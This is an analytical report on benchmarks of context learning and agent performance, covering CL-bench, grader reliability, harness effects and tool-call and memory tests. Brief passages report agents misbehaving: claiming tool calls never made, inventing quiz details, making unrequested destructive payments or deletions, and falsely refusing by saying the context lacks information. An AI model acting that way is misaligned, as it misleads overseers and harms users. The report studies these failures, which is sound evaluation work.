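The calculation is only an illustration, because a model's mistakes aren't independent. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 on CL-bench at medium reasoning effort, and it met 76.0% of the rubrics. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved about 1% of the tasks, but it solved 22.6%, so the mistakes evidently cluster. A model that misunderstands the central rule of a context probably fails many rubrics at once.

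On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 solved 19% of the tasks under the strict rule. If an answer had to meet only 60% of its rubrics, the figure would be about 77%. The order of the ten models stayed broadly the same at every threshold, so the strict rule is a reasonable way to rank them, but it is a poor guide to how much of a context a model has learned.

Models often fail a task by only a few rubrics. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one rubric on 281 tasks, about 15% of CL-bench, and would have scored 37% if it had met those rubrics. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, missed at most three rubrics in 48.3% of its failed tasks.

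Strict scoring makes sense when one omission ruins the answer. The drone delivery, for example, would be illegal without its airspace request. The scoring rule treats the omission in the electron task the same way, which makes less sense because GPT-5.2 found the right angle but didn't state the units of the coordinates.

### What the rubrics ask for

Zhong and colleagues sorted CL-bench's rubrics into two kinds. Content rubrics test which facts the answer states. Specification rubrics test whether the answer follows a local rule about its form, procedure, checks or required actions. In their example, a manual for an event log requires the log to show the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever a reserved event number is missing. A model that spots the gap but labels it `missing_id` gets the content right but fails the specification rubric.

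By this count, 55.4% of the rubrics test specifications and 22.6% test content. A rubric got a label only when GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program agreed, which left the remaining 22.0% ambiguous. Three annotators checked 300 rubrics and agreed with more than 90% of the unambiguous labels.

Following such a rule counts as context learning, since the model can learn it only from the context. Requiring this is also fairer than many of SWE-bench's hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification rubrics to the task or its context, and found 70 rubrics, or 0.4%, that a model could not have derived. The rest were too brief to judge. Under the strict rule, those 70 rubrics could make at most 70 tasks unsolvable, which is less than 4% of the benchmark.

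A model could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question and had to notice the rest in the surrounding text. A large part of the score therefore reflects whether a model keeps track of many small requirements without being reminded. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% thus underestimates the share of new subjects it can understand.

Specification rubrics account for more of the failures mainly because there are more of them. GPT-5.1 met 73.4% of the content rubrics and 76.7% of the specification rubrics, so the higher number of specification failures doesn't mean that content is easy for models.

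### How reliable the graders are

GPT-5.1 grades the answers on both benchmarks, including its own on CL-bench. To test for bias, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 Max grade answers too, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People checked the grading of 100 answers and found it more than 90% accurate. A check of 100 answers on *CL-bench Life* also found the grading more than 90% accurate. On that benchmark, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one another on grades 93.0% to 94.5% of the time.

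When most answers fail, graders can often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 14% of answers, roughly the average solve rate on *CL-bench Life*, would agree 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three pairs of graders had kappas of 0.71 to 0.77. That is good agreement, but not enough to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6, at 17.0%, is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 16.9%.

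The strict rule also magnifies grading errors. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each rubric, it would reject about 15% of perfect answers on a task with the average 16.6 rubrics (1 − 0.99^16.6), and 68% on the CL-bench task with the most rubrics, 114. Wrongly passing a rubric changes the result less often, because the answer must have met all the others. Random errors would therefore tend to lower scores, although a grader can also be systematically lenient.

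Jin and colleagues had an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, judge each rubric separately three times, and its verdicts on the same rubric agreed 88.3% of the time. If every disagreement were a random error, a single verdict would be wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of three about 1% of the time. These rates don't carry over to the official scores, because real disagreements probably concentrate on vague rubrics and the official grader, GPT-5.1, is much stronger. But the official method grades all of a task's rubrics in one call, so each rubric gets only one verdict and a majority vote can't correct errors.

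On *CL-bench Life*, the grader sees only the answer and the rubrics. The Tencent and Fudan team found that showing it the context and the task as well made it follow its grading instructions less reliably and could bias its judgment. Without them, the exact wording of each rubric matters a lot, because the grader cannot recognise a valid answer that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. The rubrics for the bank statement task did allow for an alternative reading.

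### What the error labels can distinguish

Both benchmarks label failed answers with four kinds of error. "Context ignored" means relevant information never appears in the answer. "Context misused" means the model used the information but misinterpreted it or combined it wrongly. The other two are format errors and refusals. Refusals include false claims that the context lacks the necessary information.

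| Share of failed answers (%) | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench: GPT-5.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |
| CL-bench: Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 1.5 |
| CL-bench: DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| *CL-bench Life*: GPT-5.4 | 36.0 | 79.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| *CL-bench Life*: Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9 | 76.0 | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| *CL-bench Life*: DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.1 | 83.1 | 15.3 | 1.6 |

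A failed answer can have more than one label, so GPT-5.1's percentages add up to 153.5%. We can't conclude that better formatting would fix 35% of its failures, because many of those answers had other faults too.

DeepSeek V3.2 is the only model in both comparisons. Its rate of format errors on *CL-bench Life* is less than half its rate on CL-bench, but its rate of misuse is 23 points higher. Newer models therefore can't be the only reason the benchmarks differ. CL-bench's professional material probably specifies the format of an answer more often, while a model has to piece together more from a group chat or a bank statement.

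"Misused" is the most common label for most models and the hardest to interpret. A model that combines facts wrongly may have failed to learn something from the context, or it may just reason badly. Either could explain GPT-5.4's wrong totals for the convenience stores. Context learning always involves some reasoning under Dou and colleagues' definition, but a developer can't tell from that whether to improve the model's reasoning or its ability to learn from context.

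As a further control, a tester could replace the full refund policy with a plain statement that this fault qualifies for a refund within 60 days and that the shop keeps the shipping fee. A model that still gets the amount wrong has trouble with the calculation. If it succeeds with the plain statement but fails with the full policy, it has trouble finding or interpreting the rules.

More specific labels are also more useful. For group chats and meetings, *CL-bench Life* recorded whether a model attributed a statement to the wrong person, missed that two names belonged to one person, relied on outdated information or confused people's roles. Role confusion was the most common of these errors. In one task, Alice had created a Slack channel and written its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro took Clara for Alice's subordinate and then got the rest of the reporting lines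 wrong. It had inferred authority from the wrong evidence in the chat, a mistake that poor arithmetic can't explain.

### Length and reasoning effort

Low scores might come from the difficulty of handling long inputs rather than from any special difficulty in learning. On CL-bench, most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longer contexts, at 16.2%. On *CL-bench Life*, several models did worse on longer contexts with reasoning switched off, but with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 had its best result, 23.1%, on contexts over 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 Plus also had its best result on the longest contexts.

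Neither result isolates the effect of length, because long and short tasks differ in other ways. On CL-bench Life, the longest chats and notes have about 35,000 tokens, so nearly all contexts longer than that must be behavioural records. These include the game logs, which were among the easier tasks for the leading models. On CL-bench, the category with the longest inputs was also the hardest. A cleaner experiment would add irrelevant text to the same tasks and compare the scores.

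Input length can't be the main reason models fail on CL-bench. Jin and colleagues counted 1,230 of the 1,899 tasks as having inputs under 8,000 tokens, and most models failed at least 65% of even the shortest tasks.

A one-shot score also depends on how much the model reasons. GPT-5.4 solved about 15% of *CL-bench Life* at its low reasoning setting and about 22% at its highest, with smaller gains at each step. That seven-point difference is larger than the gap between first and fifth place when the models ran at high effort. On *CL-bench*, reasoning raised Kimi K2's score by 5.7 points on average, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several groups of tasks and did worse on others. Models also use different amounts of reasoning to reach similar scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 17% on *CL-bench Life* with around 2,700 reasoning tokens per task, while Seed 2.0 Pro used about 6,700 to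 reach 15%.

A score should therefore be reported with its reasoning effort setting. It's still unclear which ability a gain from extra reasoning reflects, because a model can use the extra tokens to look for a missed passage, work through a rule or check its arithmetic.

The same model can also solve a task once and fail it the next time. *CL-bench Life* reports repeated runs of five models on 50 tasks. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose with more attempts, but only slowly after eight. The chance that every attempt succeeded fell steeply, and even GPT-5.4's dropped substantially by the fourth attempt. A single success is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably learn from that context.

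Without a human baseline, it is also unclear why models score low. If newcomers who had studied the contexts could solve 80% of CL-bench, the models' 20% would point to a weakness in the models. If the newcomers solved only 30%, the long lists of rubrics would be the more likely explanation.

### One model, several scores

In the standard one-shot test, the harness only sends the prompt and collects the answer. Adding a few steps around the same model can raise the score, even without tools or outside information.

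Zhong and colleagues built a procedure called PSCI, which calls the model four times:

1. The model lists the rules that a valid answer must follow, using only the task and its context.
2. It writes a draft with the list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each item on the list.
4. It repairs the items that the draft violates.

Jin and colleagues' method, ContextGuard, starts with a draft rather than the task's rubrics, which the model never sees. The model sorts the draft into confirmed parts and parts that may be wrong or missing, then revises only the doubtful ones. If the revision is much shorter or damages confirmed content, the harness keeps the original draft. This caution makes sense under strict scoring, where a revision that satisfies a new rubric but fails one the draft had satisfied does not raise the score. Ordinary self-revision raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by less than one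 point.

| CL-bench tasks solved (%) | Method | Single answer | With extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | PSCI | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PSCI | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | PSCI | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ContextGuard | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ContextGuard | 9.6 | 13.9 |

The two teams used different graders, so the table can't show which method is better. But the 4B model with ContextGuard beat the 9B model without it, and Gemini 3 Pro with PSCI almost matched GPT-5.1 without it.

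PSCI generates almost five times as many tokens as a single answer, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether any extra computation would help as much. With a similar number of tokens, a majority vote reached 24.1% and general self-reflection 23.0%. They also tested the first two steps alone. GPT-5.1 scored 26.1% with its own list of rules. With a list from a different task it scored 19.8%, worse than with no list, so the content of the list must matter.

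However, PSCI shows the model ten sample lists from other context-learning tasks, which may teach it what such rubrics usually require. Without the samples, the full procedure still reached 26.7%, so they account for only about a quarter of the gain.

The lists also help explain the label "context ignored". GPT-5.1's lists at least partly covered 94% of the unambiguous rubrics. Of the rubrics that it still failed with PSCI, 83% were on its list. The model had often found a rule and written it down, then broken it in its answer. A one-shot answer that breaks the same rule doesn't show whether the model noticed the rule.

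A one-shot score therefore depends on the prompt, effort setting and grader as well as the model. It is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. The gains of four to six points are small compared with the swings of more than 30 points that harnesses can cause in agent benchmarks, but they raised the scores by between a quarter and a half of their original value. The standard score is better evidence of what a model does with a context by default than of the most the model could learn from that context.

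*PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on CL-bench, but its method turns the one-shot test into an agent task. The model explores the context by writing Python code, and the harness keeps about 1,000 tokens of notes on what the context contains and how it is organised. These notes carry over to later tasks on the same context, so the model starts those tasks with information from earlier ones.

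| CL-bench tasks solved (%) | Without notes | With PEEK's notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini in RLM, a harness for exploring long texts | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-5-mini in Codex | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 in RLM | 32 | 38 |

GPT-5-mini's score ranges from 14% to 34% depending on the harness and the notes, and in Codex the model scores almost as high as the much stronger GPT-5.5 does in RLM. All the solve rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 tasks, so the four-point gain in Codex may amount to two tasks. Gu and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that collects advice on strategy instead of notes on the context. In RLM, ACE raised GPT-5-mini's score from 14% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 32% to 26%.

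## Does success in a one-shot test carry over to agent work?

A model may decide the headphones case correctly when a tester pastes the policy into its prompt, but get it wrong with a real customer because it never opens the policy. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to give a model the same tasks as both a one-shot test and agent work. Two teams did this with SWE-bench Verified and got opposite results.

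### Whole repositories in one prompt

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs tools to fix these bugs, since the whole repository is available from the start. The researchers put the code into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take 2 million tokens, and had the model write the fix directly. It solved 38.0% of the 500 tasks this way, compared with 32.0% in Agentless and 18.8% in CodeAct, an agent from the makers of OpenHands. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% from the prompt, 47.8% in Agentless and 46.4% in CodeAct.

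Agentless takes the model through fixed stages of finding, fixing and checking, so the model never decides what to do next. CodeAct lets the model choose its steps, but it may have suited Gemini 1.5 Pro badly. Agentless solved only 11.0% of the tasks with that model until Jiang and colleagues corrected how it parsed Gemini's answers. They made no such correction to CodeAct.

The test was also not purely one-shot, because in some tasks the model first had to do an easy form of retrieval. Only 21.2% of the tasks had a repository that fitted into 2 million tokens. Removing tests, comments and files in other languages raised this to 85.0%. For the rest, the model ranked the files by relevance, using their names and the text of the issue, and the prompt included as many of the top files as would fit. The prompts contained the right files in 98.8% of tasks.

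For each task, the model then wrote eight patches, and software picked one by running tests and taking a majority vote. Agentless had the same eight attempts, so that comparison is fair. Jiang and colleagues also measured results for a single patch on 100 of the tasks, and these are easier to compare with CodeAct's. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%, so both did at least as well as in CodeAct even without the selection step.

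The wording of the prompt mattered more than the selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single patches solved 32% of the tasks with the instruction to reason step by step, but only 9% without it.

### The opposite result

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, tested GPT-5-nano, a very small OpenAI model, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 31% when run as an agent in mini-SWE-agent. They then gave it 64,000-token prompts containing every file the fix had to change, along with other code from a keyword search, and it solved none. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% from the same prompts, but they did not run that model as an agent.

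| | Jiang and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared both ways | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano |
| Prompt | Up to 1 or 2 million tokens, likeliest files first | 64,000 tokens, right files guaranteed |
| Form of the patch | Old lines copied out, followed by new lines | A diff with line numbers |
| Patches per task | Eight, with one selected | One |
| Use of tests before grading | To choose among the patches | None |
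| Solved from the prompt | 38.0% and 50.8% | 0% |
| Solved with a harness | 18.8% to 47.8% | 31% |

Prompt length alone cannot explain the difference, because Gemini handled prompts many times longer. The patch format may explain much of it. A diff has to state the line where each change begins and how many lines it covers. GPT-5-nano often got these numbers wrong or tried to change files that did not exist. A grader can't apply such a patch, even if the idea for the fix is right. An agent edits the files directly and can see when an edit fails.

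Raju and colleagues do not say how many patches failed for this reason. Their result shows that a small model can fix almost a third of the bugs in small steps and none when it has to write the whole patch at once, but not that the model failed to understand the code. The one-shot test was also harder in one respect, since the agent never had to handle 64,000 tokens and its runs generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000.

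Jiang and colleagues' result instead supports the conclusion that search and tools added little for two particular models in the harnesses of the time. Better agents already existed, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CodeAct, which solved 58.0% of the tasks. By early 2026, the best agents solved about 80%.

The same model can get very different one-shot scores on similar material. Raju and colleagues cite LongSWE-bench, another test that puts the necessary files into a long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score on it, with only 22%. A single comparison of this kind therefore reflects the tester's prompt and patch format as much as whether one-shot success carries over.

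### A comparison with newer models

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models on 102 tasks from the Python libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. Each task asks for a change that makes a function run faster or use less memory without altering what it does. In the one-shot form, the model received either the files expert programmers had changed or files from a keyword search, and wrote one patch. In the agent form, it received no files but could explore the repository and run commands for up to 50 steps in OpenCode.

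| Tasks whose tests passed (%) | One response, files from keyword search | One response, right files | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 57.8 | 50.0 | 94.1 |

All three models did better as agents than in the one-shot test, even though the one-shot test gave them the right files and agents had to find them. Gemini 3.1 Flash ranked last of the three in the one-shot test but first as an agent. The grader could apply 93% of its one-shot patches, so the patch format was not the problem. Many of those patches broke the software, which an agent can discover by running the existing tests.

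The pass rates somewhat overstate the agents' success, because the tests check that the function still behaves as before, and a patch that changed nothing useful would pass. Few patches had a measurable effect on running time. The share of tasks with such an effect rose from 3.9% with one response to 14.7% as an agent for GPT-5.2, from 2.0% to 14.7% for Claude, and from 12.7% to 17.6% for Gemini. The experts' own changes had a measurable effect in 93.1% of tasks. The models therefore did badly in both settings at reducing running time, the harder part of the task, and a low one-shot score was a reasonable sign that the agent would do badly too.

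### What the tester has already decided

In a one-shot test, the tester has already chosen the documents the model needs. An agent has to find them itself, and if it has read only the page on ordinary returns, it must infer that another rule may exist before it can look for one.

The agent also has to choose among tools, which a one-shot test does not include. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, took tasks from seven benchmarks and put all their tools into one list. The average scores of ten models fell by between 7% and 31% of their original values. In the customer service tasks, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls went to tools meant for other kinds of work.

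One-shot tests can partly measure how well a model judges sources. A tester can put both the current refund policy and an outdated help page into a prompt, and some group chats in *CL-bench Life* contain plans that a later message cancels. But the tester controls how much misleading material the prompt contains, whereas an agent that writes a poor query may retrieve only misleading material.

An agent can also notice an error and act on the feedback, which often helps. If the payment tool rejects an amount, the agent can reread the policy and correct itself. In a one-shot test, it can't correct a mistake after answering. More interaction doesn't always help, though. When Li and colleagues had agents keep working until they had used a set number of tokens, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell as the allowance grew. Agents sometimes failed with a large allowance on tasks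 they had solved with a small one. Each allowance was tested in a separate run, so some of these reversals are due to chance.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, describes other failures that have little to do with understanding a text. A model that does well on static tests may still leave out a necessary tool call, report a call it never made, or drift from its instructions over a long run.

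### More material, same instructions

Some benchmarks vary an agent's context while it carries out a task, which gets closer to testing these abilities than a single prompt can. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 tasks in which testers can increase the amount of material without changing the instructions. In one, an agent has to find a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then list them in a spreadsheet by starting time. A program generates as many courses, announcements and messages as the tester wants.

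Zeng and colleagues measured each environment's size as the total number of tokens the agent would need to read. They used seven sizes and made five versions of each task at each size, giving 75 runs per size for each model.

| Tasks solved (%) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
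| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost everything in the smallest environments, so it understood the instructions and could operate the tools. Its failures in larger environments must come from the amount of material, but there could be several reasons for this. A larger environment has more pages to fetch and more records to copy, so a small chance of error on each one would lower the solve rate even if the model had no trouble with long contexts. Claude's context window also holds only 200,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest part of the history when a run exceeded that limit.

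The transcripts contain different kinds of failure. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. Another was told to keep the column names in a file but changed them. A third read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A one-shot test with the full catalogue in the prompt would rule out the first failure, but the other two could occur with any long prompt.

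For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens. As the environment grew further, the agents therefore looked at a smaller share of it, a drop that a test of reading ability would not show.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a different harness in environments of 128,000 tokens. The model scored 34.0% in their simple harness and 26.7% in Claude Agent, a fuller harness from Anthropic that can summarise the history and start helper agents. In Claude Agent, the model often started helpers without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context on them, and then had to do the work itself. In some runs it invented details of quizzes and assignments. The drop is only five or six runs out of 75, so it could be due to chance, but the transcripts show how extra features can interfere with a model's work.

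Anthropic's programmatic tool calling helped much more, raising Claude's score to 49.3%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 38.7% to 49.3%, using a version that Zeng and colleagues wrote. In this method, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, so most of the raw data never enters the context. A one-shot test of how well a model reads 128,000 tokens would therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent performs when it works this way.

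### Reusing earlier work

In a one-shot test, an agent starts each task without experience from earlier ones. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents benefit from such experience, as a programmer does from having fixed a related bug. It starts with 1,100 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench and adds 376 that the projects' own records link to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first attempted the 1,100 tasks in Claude Code, and its transcripts formed the store of experience. A transcript averages about 25,600 tokens, and the summary at its end averages about 217.

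On a smaller set of 99 linked tasks, Zhu and colleagues varied what the agent could see of this earlier work.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 26.3% |
| All transcripts, choosing for itself | 26.3% |
| The transcript of the linked task | 27.3% |
| All summaries, choosing for itself | 22.2% |
| The summary of the linked task | 34.3% |

The agent did better with the right summary, but the right transcript, which was about a hundred times longer, made almost no difference. When the agent had to choose among the summaries, it picked the right one in only 36.4% of tasks and did slightly worse than with no summary. A one-shot test would correspond to the last row, where someone else has already chosen the summary, so it would not test the agent's choice of summary, which was the step that went wrong most often.

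The gap between the first and last rows is only eight tasks. On the full set of 376 tasks, the right summary raised the solve rates of five agents by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may not reflect learning from experience. In at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the same code change had resolved both the earlier issue and the new one, so a summary of the earlier issue could reveal the solution to the new one. Other summaries may have misled the agent, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept transcripts of failed attempts in the store.

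*Context-Bench*, a leaderboard from the agent software company Letta, has two parts that both require an agent to find its own context. In the first, the agent searches data files to answer questions. In the second, it selects and loads "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. Language models grade both parts.

Two tests of finding and using context, one with files and one with skills, can rank the same models very differently, so a one-shot test of context learning is unlikely to predict both. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked ninth of ten models on the files test, with 43%, but had the highest score of 22 entries for using skills, 72%. Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth on the files test, with 80%, but eighteenth at completing the tasks in the skills test.

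The skills part also scores task completion and proper use of the skills separately. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 85% on completion and 63% on skill use. It may have completed some tasks using prior knowledge, in which case the 85% overstates how much it learned from the skills. Running the tasks without the skills would help to settle this, as the no-context control does for CL-bench.

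### Do one-shot scores predict agent scores?

Models that do well on one-shot tests might still tend to be good agents, even if the tests leave out a lot. Researchers can check this by testing many models both ways and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Li and colleagues, who combined the tools of seven benchmarks, also gave their ten models three one-shot tests on long texts. They report that scores on these tests had mostly weak correlations with agent scores, especially for coding and tool use. The clearest link was between a test of tracking repeated references and the agent tasks that mainly required calculating from long documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on the long-text tests but ranked sixth as an agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fourth on the tests and second as an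 agent.

However, the overall averages that Li and colleagues published do correlate, at about 0.46. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, but the true relationship could also be fairly strong.

*APTBench* (2025) found an even weaker connection between agent benchmarks and older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, with mostly negative correlations. Strong models may differ too little on these older tests for the differences to mean much, so the negative correlations probably don't show that being worse at mathematics makes a model a better agent.

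Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted agent scores much better by selecting individual questions instead of using whole tests. For each of four agent benchmarks, they picked 100 questions from about 60,000 in 19 non-agent benchmarks, choosing those on which models' results tracked their agent scores. They then fitted a formula to predict the agent score from those results. To test the method, they left out one of 14 models, repeated the selection without it, and predicted its agent score.

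The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81. Running the questions costs less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation. The method ranked models less accurately on SWE-bench Verified, where the correlation was 0.67. That correlation was only 0.39 before Song and colleagues adjusted the formula for chance variation in the agent scores, so this result is not very robust.

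A test can predict an agent's scores without measuring the abilities the agent needs. SWE-bench Verified contains only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted its scores involve images, such as visual puzzles and screenshots of web pages. These questions separate strong models from weaker ones, and the strong models also tend to fix more bugs. A developer could use scores on these questions to decide which model to test further, but picture puzzles would be a poor way to train a coding agent.

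None of these three studies includes CL-bench, and none of the work on CL-bench described above reports a correlation with agent scores, so how well it predicts agent work is an open question. The answer may also depend on the agent test and the size of the environment, because there is no single ranking of agents across them. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 on CL-bench. In *LOCA-bench*, it was ahead at every environment size up to 96,000 tokens and behind at the two larger sizes. The two models were almost level on the bank test.

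### Predicting use and finding faults

A shop that wants to know how many refunds an agent will get right should test that agent on refunds. The test then includes the search, the tools, the harness and the chance to recover from mistakes, along with any problems that arise only when these are combined. The comparisons on *SWE-Opt* support this. Of the three models compared, the one whose patches passed most often in agent work had the worst one-shot results when given the right files.

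That advantage shrinks when the benchmark differs from the work people do. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared gains on coding benchmarks with changes in users' ratings of a coding agent, across several kinds of task. The correlation was 0.66 when the agent's model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, but −0.11 in the comparison between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The users were working with the agent, and a benchmark in which the agent works alone cannot measure how well it works with people. So an end-to-end score predicts performance well on similar tasks in the same harness, but with much less certainty for a tool that people use every day.

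Defenders of one-shot tests can also reply that a forecast does not show a developer what to fix. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash scores 94.1% as an agent, which suggests that it rarely breaks the software it edits. But its one-shot result suggests that about half of its first drafts break it, and that the model depends on running the tests to find out. A developer whose project has few tests would want to know this and could not learn it from the agent score alone.

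## Which tests, run together, would locate a failure?

Sarıkayak and colleagues discovered Gemini 3.1 Flash's reliance on running tests only by comparing agent and one-shot runs of the same tasks. But a gap between the two scores can also come from searching, calling tools or remembering. Other benchmarks test tool calls and memory separately, and a developer can apply their methods to the agent's own tasks.

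### Separate tests of tool calls and memory

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can turn a request into a correct function call, or tool call. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) scores six stages of tool use separately. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant.

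| Test | What the model receives | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, structure check | Function descriptions and a request | Whether the call names the right function and has valid inputs |
| BFCL, execution check | Function descriptions and a request | Whether the call works when a program runs it |
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | A series of requests, and simulated services such as a file system or a travel agency | Whether the services end each turn in the correct state and the model obtained the required results |
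| T-Eval | One stage of a task that uses tools | That stage alone |
| LongMemEval, full history | About 115,000 tokens of earlier chats, and a question | The answer |
| LongMemEval, evidence only | Only the chats that contain the answer, and the question | The answer |

In a BFCL version of the refund, the user would ask for $80 back on order 4417, and the model would write a call such as `issue_refund(order="4417", amount=80)`. The model would not need the policy, because the user has stated the amount. The structure check would fail a call without an order number, but it would pass a correct call for an order the shop had already refunded. The execution check runs the call, so it could catch that problem.

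Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, also tried five prepared calls on each of 400 BFCL tasks. The structure check accepted every correct call and rejected every call with a wrong name, a false value or empty inputs, so it is reliable for what it measures. The early execution check was less reliable. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports unstable results on tasks that used outside services, because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls.

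Writing one correct call is much easier than completing a series of requests. *ProCredit* (2026) tested two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They scored 85.7% and 87.2% on the structure check for single calls, but 52.4% and 52.3% on the multi-turn tasks.

The multi-turn grader also doesn't check much of what the model did along the way. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-Bench* that extra calls don't lower the score as long as the final state is right. A model that stops to ask before deleting a file fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. On this test, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for function calling, averaged 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9%. When Kovalenko and Redchych also failed any conversation with a repeated change or an unrequested destructive call, such as an extra payment or deletion, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell to 53.6%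 and Claude to 59.1%. A shop choosing a model to issue refunds would probably care more about these stricter scores.

BFCL's overall score is a poor measure of tool-calling ability because it combines several abilities. In the current version, web search and memory make up 40% of the score and multi-turn tasks another 30%, according to the *bfcl v4* documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit.

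The required format can matter as much as the model's grasp of the task. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 BFCL tasks, having them write the tool calls either as JSON or as a short Python program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with Python. GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.3% with JSON but 55.0% with Python, because the way it wrote line breaks made its programs crash.

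T-Eval shows a similar effect within single stages, though the available results are for older models. In *ToLeaP* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.6% at following the instructions for a call when it answered in plain text and 98.7% in JSON. It scored 93.6% in plain text and 62.5% in JSON at retrieval, which in T-Eval means picking the right tool from a list. A tester who used only one format would have misjudged which stage was weak.

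For memory, the most useful comparison is between LongMemEval's two versions. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant chats, and 60.6% when given the whole history. Both prompts contained the answer, so the irrelevant chats must have caused the drop.

Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's memory feature, which stored facts about the user during chats. On 97 questions with short histories, ChatGPT running GPT-4o scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 91.8% when given the full history. The gap comes largely from what the software stored, because ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts. These results are from August 2024 and current models may do much better, but the method still works. EvalScope's *LongMemEval* lists the evidence-only version as a subset.

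### Four conditions on the same tasks

High scores on BFCL and LongMemEval would not show why an agent mishandles refunds, because the shop has different tools, documents and customers. Suppose the shop has 100 past cases with known correct outcomes. A tester could run one model on all of them in four conditions:

1. Full agent: the model gets the customer's message and has to search, decide and issue the refund.
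2. Informed agent: the harness and tools stay the same, but the first prompt also contains the policy pages and order record that the case requires.
3. Single answer: the model gets the same information as the informed agent, but no tools, and responds once.
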